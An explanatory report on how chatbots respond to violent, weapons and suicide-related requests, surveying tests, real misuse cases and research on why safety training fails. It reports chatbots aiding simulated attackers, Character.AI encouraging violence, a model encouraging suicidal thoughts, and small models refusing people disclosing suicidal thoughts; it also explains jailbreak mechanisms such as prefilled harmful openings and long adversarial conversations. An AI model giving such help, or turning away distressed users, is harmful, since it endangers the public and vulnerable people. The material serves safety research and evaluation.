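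The differences between chatbots were much larger than that. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of 72 answers, or 68%.

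Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of 12% for all ten chatbots, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Claude therefore accounts for about 55 of the roughly 86 answers that discouraged violence, and the other nine chatbots discouraged it in about 5% of their answers.

Claude did far better than most of its competitors, but it still failed to refuse in 23 of 72 answers. AFP's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, cited Claude as proof that "this risk is entirely preventable", but Claude's results don't show that anyone can prevent it entirely.

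### Dangerous answers and ordinary facts

OpenAI called the study misleading. The objection has some merit, because CCDH counted very different kinds of answers as help. The table shows some of the requests the chatbots received after the two alarming messages.

| Request | How dangerous is an answer without the earlier messages? |
|---|---|
| A map of a particular high school | Harmless; useful to any pupil or parent |
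| Shops that sell knives or guns nearby | Mostly harmless for an adult, less so for a 13-year-old |
| A hunting rifle for a distant target | Ordinary advice for a hunter |
| Which bomb fragments injure people more | Dangerous whoever asks |

Only the last of these answers would be alarming on its own. ChatGPT gave it at length to a user who had just expressed hatred of Jews, and offered to make a comparison chart. Character.AI went further by encouraging violence in seven cases, and it once suggested using a gun on a health insurance company's chief executive.

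So ChatGPT's 61% is not the rate at which it gives attackers dangerous knowledge, since a school map, for example, is no secret. But the test also checked whether a chatbot connects a request with what the same user wrote a minute earlier, and a request for a school map is a fair way to check that. A shop assistant who sells kitchen knives should still turn away a customer who has just been asking about school stabbings. When a tester asked where to buy knives in Dublin, Claude refused, listed the worrying questions the tester had asked earlier, and gave crisis contacts.

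Google's defence has the same gap. The company told AFP that the testers had used an older model, and that its current one gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web contains. That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether Gemini should have given that user the answer.

Another weakness is that the testers scored only answers from alarming conversations, so a chatbot that refused to give anyone a school map would have scored perfectly on that request. To find out whether chatbots respond to the warning signs or to the request alone, testers would also have to send the same requests without the first two messages.

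According to Gizmodo, Meta and Microsoft said they had already made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had newer models in place. Two months later, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) held a long conversation with ChatGPT while posing as someone who might be planning a mass shooting. The reporter never stated a plan to kill but mentioned notorious school massacres and asked which rifle to choose. ChatGPT stopped cooperating only after it had offered plenty of encouragement and tactical ideas. The conversation shows that the March fixes had not solved the problem, at least for a user who hinted at violence without declaring it. However, one conversation can't provide a failure rate, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

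Safety also depends on which model the chatbot is running. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes an October 2025 NBC News finding that an adversarial prompt could get weapons instructions from several of OpenAI's models. The prompt worked on smaller models, but the main GPT-5 model refused. ChatGPT switched to smaller models when users reached their usage limit, so a user could lose some protection just by talking for long enough.

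### Real users and real attacks

All of these tests used invented attackers. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in or after the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*).

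OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It said it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. It also said that it trains its models to decline harmful requests and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk for biology at launch, then lowered the rating that autumn even though employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Without the evidence behind the lower rating, it is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have learned that the danger was smaller than it had feared, or it may have given more weight to the downsides of refusals.

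Hundreds of users is about one in a million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The true number could be higher, since the count covers only people OpenAI noticed. The count is also of people who asked, and the accounts of the report don't include how many of them got a usable answer or whether any of them made anything. Still, real people ask for this kind of help and ChatGPT has sometimes given it, and this is much stronger evidence of both than a simulation would be.

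Attackers have also used chatbots for more conventional violence. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help with terrorism, extremism or mass violence. Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over a university shooting that killed two people, after the state's attorney general reviewed chat logs linked to the suspect. OpenAI says its chatbot is "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

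Banning a user's account may achieve little, as the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier for use linked to violence, but didn't tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, then killed eight people. The family of a wounded child is suing OpenAI.

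People with bad intentions may still be able to use Claude, despite its good test results. In *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, Elgan (2026) discusses a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse of its models. According to Elgan, the report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in work on ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Engineers on a weapons programme can ask for help with programming or calculation without mentioning a weapon, and neither of the two large tests measures how a model responds to such requests.

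### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

Companies often respond to such findings by pointing out that the information is already public. Whether this is a good defence depends on uplift, which for a given person is

U = P(success | chatbot and other sources) − P(success | other sources only)

Repeating a dangerous fact provides no uplift if the person would have found it anyway. But a chatbot can provide uplift using only public information, by choosing the relevant facts from many web pages, putting them in order and correcting the user's mistakes.

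Pearl gives an example in which a chatbot probably gave attackers little extra help. Members of the militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practiced a lot, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would have helped them just as much.

For biological weapons, the disagreement is mostly about which step is hardest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50% chance of getting correct information, a 10% chance of getting the right materials and a 2% chance of having enough practical skill, and needs all three. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 1,000. A chatbot that supplied perfect information would raise this to two in 1,000. If it also coached the novice through failed attempts, raising the chance of sufficient skill to 10%, the total would be ten in 1,000.

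Sceptics think chatbots mainly help by providing information. Experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, caution that making a viable biological weapon still takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on work. Developers also say the published examples don't meaningfully increase what an untrained person can do. But Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic, worries that chatbots can combine scientific guidance with strategic planning, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. He wants companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users.

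Esvelt showed in 2023 that ChatGPT could give accurate instructions for assembling a deadly pathogen, and had a colleague take the unassembled components to a White House meeting. This was striking evidence that the model could provide such information, but much weaker evidence that it would help a novice, because Esvelt, as an expert, could tell good instructions from bad ones.

Trained people may gain the most, and some specialists Ynetnews cites worry about them in particular. In the invented example, a trained biologist might have a 50% chance of sufficient skill, instead of a novice's 2%. Perfect information would raise the biologist's chance of success from 2.5% to 5%, an increase 25 times as large as the novice's. But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and OpenAI's public warnings have concentrated on novices. In June 2025 it expected some successors to its o3 model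 to reach its high-risk level for biology and was worried about what it called "novice uplift", according to Fortune (2025).

Tests that only compare the information in a chatbot's answers with what is online work less well for shootings and stabbings, because they would miss the chatbot's influence on the attacker. These attacks usually require little technical knowledge, so the facts in an answer may add almost nothing. But a chatbot can help someone turn a grievance into a plan, or encourage them when they have doubts, which search results can't do. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT became the attacker's trusted confidant and ally.

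None of the tests here measured U directly. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark comes closest, but its graders judged text, not what a person managed to do with it. A better experiment would randomly give some people a chatbot and others only a search engine, then have them attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues had a similar design, and chatbots gave its participants no advantage. Would-be attackers might likewise fail to make good use of a chatbot, although they may be more persistent than study volunteers.

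### Why rare failures matter more for biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that biology worries him more than any other area of AI risk. His reasons were its "very large potential for destruction" and the difficulty of defending against it, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The first reason affects how low a failure rate has to be. A rough estimate of the harm is

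expected deaths = requests × failure rate × chance that an answer leads to an extra attack × deaths per attack

Suppose people make 100,000 requests a year for help with knife or gun attacks, a chatbot gives harmful answers to 30% of them, and one in 10,000 of those answers leads to an attack that kills two people and wouldn't otherwise have happened. The expected toll is six deaths a year. Now suppose people make only 1,000 requests a year about biological weapons and the chatbot gives harmful answers to just 1% of them, but an attack would kill a million people. If one in 10,000 harmful answers again leads to an attack, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

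These numbers are invented, and biological weapons are much harder to use than knives. But even if the chance that an answer leads to an attack were 100 times smaller for biological weapons, the expected toll would still be ten deaths a year, more than for knives and guns. The estimate depends most on that chance, which nobody knows. The failure rate hardly matters if the chance is practically zero because almost nobody can do the laboratory work. But if better models make that work easier, a failure rate that was tolerable last year may now be too high.

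In the original example, the chatbot's failure rate on biological weapons would have to fall from 1% to about one in 17,000 to bring the expected toll down to six. By the rule of three, testers would need about 50,000 independent trials without a failure to establish that rate, 20 times the number of answers in the whole Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Even that would not cover wordings the testers hadn't tried. Developers therefore add separate safeguards for biology instead of relying on safety tuning alone. The UK AI Security Institute has found these safeguards harder to defeat in newer systems, but not impossible.

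## Why does the same request get different answers in different wording or longer conversations?

In the earlier tests, chatbots complied more often with requests about weapons or suicide when the requests looked academic. Some of this is sensible, because a stated purpose is evidence about what the user will do with the answer. But some adversarial prompts get chatbots to comply without giving any information about the user.

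Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may affect the same answer. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers change one thing in the model or its training and check whether the answers change. Other evidence fits a proposed cause but may fit others equally well.

### Rewards for helping and for avoiding harm

Developers reward a chatbot both for helping and for avoiding harm, and these goals conflict in many requests. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Wei and colleagues identified this conflict as one of two basic ways safety training fails. When a user says a request is for education or research, the chatbot has more reason to help, so it gives relatively less weight to the danger.

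Suppose a refusal scores 0 and a full answer scores 1 − 4q, where q is the grader's estimate of the chance that the answer will do harm. The full answer scores higher than the refusal whenever q is below 25%. If the grader estimates q at 40% for a request with no context, the full answer scores −0.6, which is worse than refusing. If the user claims to be a researcher and this lowers the estimate to 20%, the same answer, with the same dangerous content, scores 0.2, and training makes it more probable.

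Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models trained on mixtures of data from 100% helpfulness to 100% harmlessness, in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they had learned to prefer the wrong answers. Larger models were less affected by the choice of mixture.

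Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked inside reward models for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. On one test, the harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher about 99% of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 6% of the time when answering was right.

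Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the neurons (small computing units) that were most active on each kind of data. Without their harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness-only models lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and got slightly better at helpfulness tasks. Switching off helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. Nearly half of these neurons served both goals. When they copied the activity of the shared neurons into a model trained on both goals, the model shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model.

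These interventions show that the two goals interfere with each other in reward models. But the models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and they only score answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the conflict makes a finished chatbot fail.

The conflict may also be hard to remove through training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared several ways of training AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Training that made the agents safer also made them less helpful, and one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both goals at once led to the same trade-off, even though the training data included responses that did well on both. An agent could often be both safe and helpful by gathering information and offering the user clear options without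 acting.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI tries to ease the conflict by scoring safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way to give partial or general answers when the details could be dangerous, so the model has an option besides full compliance and refusal. But it still has to judge which details are dangerous for the person asking.

### Gaps in the safety examples

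Pretraining teaches a model to understand requests in far more forms than developers can cover with safety examples. Wei and colleagues blame this mismatch for many failures. A model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form and still not refuse it, because none of its refusal examples looked like that. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports support for this explanation from tests that combined several ways of disguising a request, on the theory that a model can resist each one separately but fail when they are combined.

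The low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons fits this explanation, but it may also be low because developers have stricter rules for other weapons, such as explosives. A better test is to add the missing examples and see whether the failures stop. One such experiment concerned the way an answer begins.

### The first words of an answer

A model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on is

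P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Safety tuning can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model less likely to start one. The model then almost always opens with a refusal, but if it does start a harmful answer, it is just as likely to complete it as before.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that older models had learned something close to this shortcut. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96% of 330 harmful requests. The untuned version gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but a few opening words were enough to make it look almost safe. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers made it begin with "I cannot", and to 2% with a slightly longer apology.

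The team also found that the per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and untuned models was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned models continued it more than half the time.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes a harmful answer, so the reward model has nothing to penalise.

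Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples themselves. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, often paired with answers that started harmfully and then turned into refusals. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. Varying the randomness of the model's word choice produced harmful answers to 11% of requests, down from 55%. One kind of adversarial prompt still worked 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model's scores on general tests barely changed.

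The experiment is strong evidence that shallow tuning caused many of this one model's failures. It also supports the idea that gaps in the examples matter, because filling one fixed much of the problem. Shallow tuning would explain why small changes in wording can have large effects. If a phrase makes a cooperative opening slightly more natural, the rest of the answer may follow with little resistance. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, considers deeper tuning necessary but not sufficient, according to Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

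Later research explains the shortcut in more detail. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds that the training signal is strong for early tokens and fades for later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. If the first training step barely changes the later tokens, the signal there stays weak in the steps that follow.

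Newer methods train a model to reason about the request before it replies. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and commits to a decision. The effect of training extended across the assessment and was strongest near the decision, not at the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, which is evidence that the decision controls the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its training changed the model's reasoning and final answers throughout on safety questions, but had little effect on general ones. As Qi and colleagues point out, such changes don't necessarily make a model safer, because divergence measures only how far the model has moved.

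Safety tuning may not always be shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes only that the evidence is compatible with shallow tuning in selected models and settings. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many of today's chatbots reason before they answer, so they may not share its weakness to the same degree.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A chatbot that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two cases apart by examining activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token.

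One study compared harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, after the formatting marks that end the input, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

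Researchers can compute a direction by subtracting the average activations for one cluster from the average for the other, then push the model along it by adding it to the activations. Zhao and colleagues did this while asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though it made the model refuse the same request when the question about harm was left out.

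These interventions, on versions of Llama and Qwen, are good evidence that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless and answer one it represents as harmful. Some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. The same researchers built a detector that uses the harm signal. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the adversarial prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

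But the harm signal may be partly an artefact. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated a harmfulness direction in the same way for 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the signal depended largely on which token came last in the request. This casts doubt on the clusters more than on the steering experiment, because steering a signal that only tracked the last token shouldn't change whether the model classifies a request as dangerous. *HARC* (2026) adds some indirect support for Zhao and colleagues. It reports that training models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions worked together made the models safer without reducing their general abilities.

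If refusal is a separate mechanism, it can also activate when it shouldn't. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, most of them from people disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Suicide-prevention guidance favours staying engaged with these people, but one small model, Phi-4-mini, refused to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset.

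The team found a refusal direction using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and removed it from the activations of two models. Phi-4-mini had refused 95% of harmful requests and now refused 12%, while Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 87% to refusing 2%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The models also refused far fewer of the posts about suicide, so the mechanism that made them refuse dangerous requests also made them turn away people in distress.

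The table shows results for posts from a Reddit forum on suicide. The sample includes every post that the model had originally refused, so refusals are more common than in the full set. In the last condition, unaltered models received labels for the themes in each post and a response protocol written with clinicians.

| Model and condition | Refused to engage | Named the suicide risk | Reply had at least one risky feature |
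|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unaltered | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, with protocol | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with protocol | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Without the refusal direction, the models engaged with more people, but their replies were poor, with risky features such as ignoring what the person had disclosed, giving false information and agreeing uncritically. The protocol made the models both more willing to engage and much safer, so it must have done more than suppress refusals. When the researchers put the refusal component back into Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol, refusals rose to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a risky feature.

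Without the protocol, the labels increased the share of risky replies in four of the eight models on the full set of Reddit posts, and significantly reduced it in none. A model can therefore have the right information about a person's state and still fail to use it well, much as in DistressBench. The study is limited because GPT-5 nano judged all the replies, each test used a single post, and the researchers altered only two small models.

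### Salmani and Lewis's long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. This is good evidence that the problem existed, because OpenAI can see how its product behaves with real users and had little to gain from the admission. But the company gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards weakened.

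Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how safety declined in three open-weight models. They tested two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

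The study numbers each message by depth. The opening request is depth 0, the chatbot's replies have odd numbers, and the simulated user's follow-ups have even ones. Depth 11 is therefore the chatbot's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

In the short experiment, the chatbot wrote two replies at each step and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each. This produced 2,048 different conversations by depth 11, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request. Branching makes the number of conversations grow exponentially, so for the long experiment they followed single paths, with 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

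| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share fell mostly in the early replies, dropping by an average of 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A single-turn test would have missed nearly all of this drop, most of which would have shown up in a test of five or six turns.

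Replies became less safe on average as conversations went on. Having more chances to fail would not by itself cause this fall. If every reply had the same chance of being unsafe, a longer conversation would contain more unsafe replies, but the 51st would be as likely to be safe as the first. The percentages also understate how many conversations went wrong at some point, because a conversation with a safe reply at depth 101 may contain unsafe ones before it.

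Earlier messages probably affect the replies. As the long conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved, although a follow-up that looks harmless can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model makes a concession, it stays in the text the model is continuing and makes another concession more likely. Models may also use information unevenly across a long text, or go along with a user's position. The experiment doesn't isolate any of these causes. Researchers could isolate the effect of earlier concessions by replacing them with refusals while keeping the conversation the same length.

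The study shows that a good first reply can be followed by a steep decline, but it doesn't give a failure rate for chatbots in general. It used only two requests, and its models are much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots. In the short experiment, each first-reply figure is based on 20 replies, so even a score of 100% is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The only judge was an automated classifier, which may have trouble with partial refusals and medical information. The simulated user never gave up, whereas most people would stop asking or go elsewhere long before the 50th follow-up.

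### Conversations with vulnerable users

Risk can also build up when the user isn't trying to break the rules. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test with 30 kinds of simulated user. Each combined a vulnerability, such as depression or mania, with an aim, such as getting reassurance or permission for something risky. The users had instructions not to ask directly for steps towards self-harm, violence or crime. Each simulated user held three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in all. The conversations had a median of eight turns (one user message and one reply each) and a maximum of ten.

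An automated judge scored every turn for concerning behaviour. Scores tended to rise as conversations went on, and they rose fastest for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, and some got worse almost at once and stayed bad. In others, the chatbot's behaviour got worse and then improved. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk and Grok 4 the highest, though newer models have since replaced both.

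Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to a loop in which ordinary kind replies reinforce the illness. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. The relief makes them more likely to ask again, which keeps the compulsion going. Each reply might look fine on its own. The results fit this explanation, because the risk depended on how the user's vulnerability and aim combined, but the team didn't test it by breaking the loop. They also used language models to simulate the users and score the replies. A second model's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, which shows that the scoring is consistent but not that it predicts harm to patients.

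Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) intervene on a related cause in *The Assistant Axis*. They started from the idea that tuning teaches a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, out of the many it could play. They had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across these roles from the average for the normal assistant to get a direction along which they could measure how far a model had moved out of character.

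Emotional disclosures and questions that pushed a model to reflect on its own workings made the models drift, while coding and practical questions kept them in character. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along this direction made the model's behaviour in that conversation safer, and across the researchers' tests it reduced harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable. Drift therefore helps cause such failures in these models. It may not explain much of the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, because their simulated user was persistent rather than distressed.

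ChatGPT has become safer in long conversations since OpenAI's admission, at least on the company's own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further training to connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the chat. In long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

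OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A model that was already 95% reliable couldn't improve by 50%, so the May test must have been harder than the October one.

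## How much of the protection comes from the product around the model?

Companies add filters, instructions and checks around a tuned model, and these can stop a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. How much protection they add varies widely. In tests from 2026, some apps did not answer dangerous questions that the company's model answered through the API, while other apps were no safer than the API.

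### One message through a chatbot product

Suppose a 15-year-old has been telling a chatbot for an hour that life feels hopeless, and then asks about methods of suicide. In a product with all the common safeguards, seven of them would apply to that message.

The first is the account. A company that knows a user's age can apply stricter rules or keep the user out. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the safeguards of six companies as of February 2026. Claude was for adults only, Grok accepted users from the age of 13, and ChatGPT had separate protections for teenagers. But children can often give a false age, and a banned user can open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

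An input filter then checks the message, usually with a classifier. An explicit question about suicide methods is easy to catch. When Gemini's filter classified a message as probably about suicide or self-harm, the app showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss a question that is alarming only because of earlier messages.

The next part of the product is the system instructions, text that the company places before the conversation. The company might use them to tell the model to take extra care with teenagers, for example. It can change them without retraining the model, but the model doesn't always follow them.

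The tuned model then writes its answer. It is the only layer that can respond well, such as by asking whether the teenager is safe, and it has the whole conversation to work from. But its tuning may fail, especially after an hour of chatting.

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can catch dangerous content even when the request looked innocent. It is less useful against an answer, such as an ordinary fact about a medicine, that is harmless for most readers but dangerous for the person asking.

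Claude's app also shows a crisis banner when a classifier detects signs of suicide or self-harm. The banner doesn't remove anything from the answer, and it may fail to appear. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 cases of suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 58%. Even a reliable banner offers limited help. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians don't regard a helpline number as a safety plan, and that teenagers with depression or anxiety do better when one professional introduces them directly to the next than when they get an electronic referral.

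Finally, human reviewers may read conversations that the software has flagged. They can notice patterns that build up over weeks, but only after the user has seen the answers. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not reporting self-harm, to respect users' privacy. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a human helper.

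Three of these layers can stop harmful text outright, and the text reaches the user only if all three fail:

P(harm) = P(input filter misses) × P(model fails | input filter missed) × P(output filter misses | both failed)

If an input filter missed 20% of dangerous requests, the model answered 5% and an output filter missed 10% of the answers, only one dangerous request in 1,000 would succeed, provided the layers failed independently. But messages that get past the input filter may have unusual wording that also confuses the model and the output filter. If those two layers each failed on half the messages that reached them, one request in 20 would succeed. Layers therefore add the most protection when they fail on different messages. They mostly did in Stamatis and colleagues' audit of Ash, where the model nearly always offered crisis resources when the classifier had missed a risk.

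### The same questions in the app and through the API

The simplest way to measure what the product adds is to send identical messages to the app and to the API. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, run in March 2026 with the 30 suicide questions that McBain and colleagues had used a year earlier. The researchers put each question to each of five chatbots 100 times in the app and 100 times through the API with no system instructions, for 30,000 responses in all. An automated judge labelled each response as direct or not, and it agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

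Overall, 77.4% of the API responses were direct, compared with 62.2% of the app responses. The gap was much larger for the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer. The table shows the share of direct responses, with each chatbot's rate calculated from the study's results for individual questions.

| Chatbot | High risk, API | High risk, app | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app |
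|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude | 95.4% | 60.6% | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini | 64.8% | 85.2% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok | 98.8% | 17.6% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 80.0% | 37.8% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| All five | 80.1% | 48.4% | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The averages combine results that went in opposite directions. Claude, Grok and Llama were far more restrictive in their apps than through their APIs. Gemini's app was more willing than its API to answer high-risk questions, and ChatGPT's app answered more very-high-risk questions than its API did, though still few.

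Safety tuning was enough for the most clearly harmful requests. Three of the six very-high-risk questions asked how someone could make sure that an attempt succeeded, and no model answered any of them directly in 1,500 tries through the API. The models answered the other three, which were factual questions about lethality, about half the time through the API and 9% of the time in the apps. So the apps' extra layers mostly reduced answers to questions that look like requests for information, which are the hardest for tuned models to judge.

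Cantor and colleagues did not grade how dangerous the direct responses were, and some of the high-risk questions can be answered with public health statistics. Among the direct responses to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 74% in the apps and 64% through the API also referred the user to help. The study covers only single messages in English.

Few people talk to a chatbot directly through the API, but many use products that other companies have built on it. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts, a situation the game's developer never planned for. Most of these products have some instructions of their own, so the team expects their rates to fall between those of the API and the app.

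### Why Transluce found little difference

Transluce, which used simulated users to measure how much newer models had improved, also compared models in consumer apps with models accessed through APIs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to do this. It found that, apart from crisis banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

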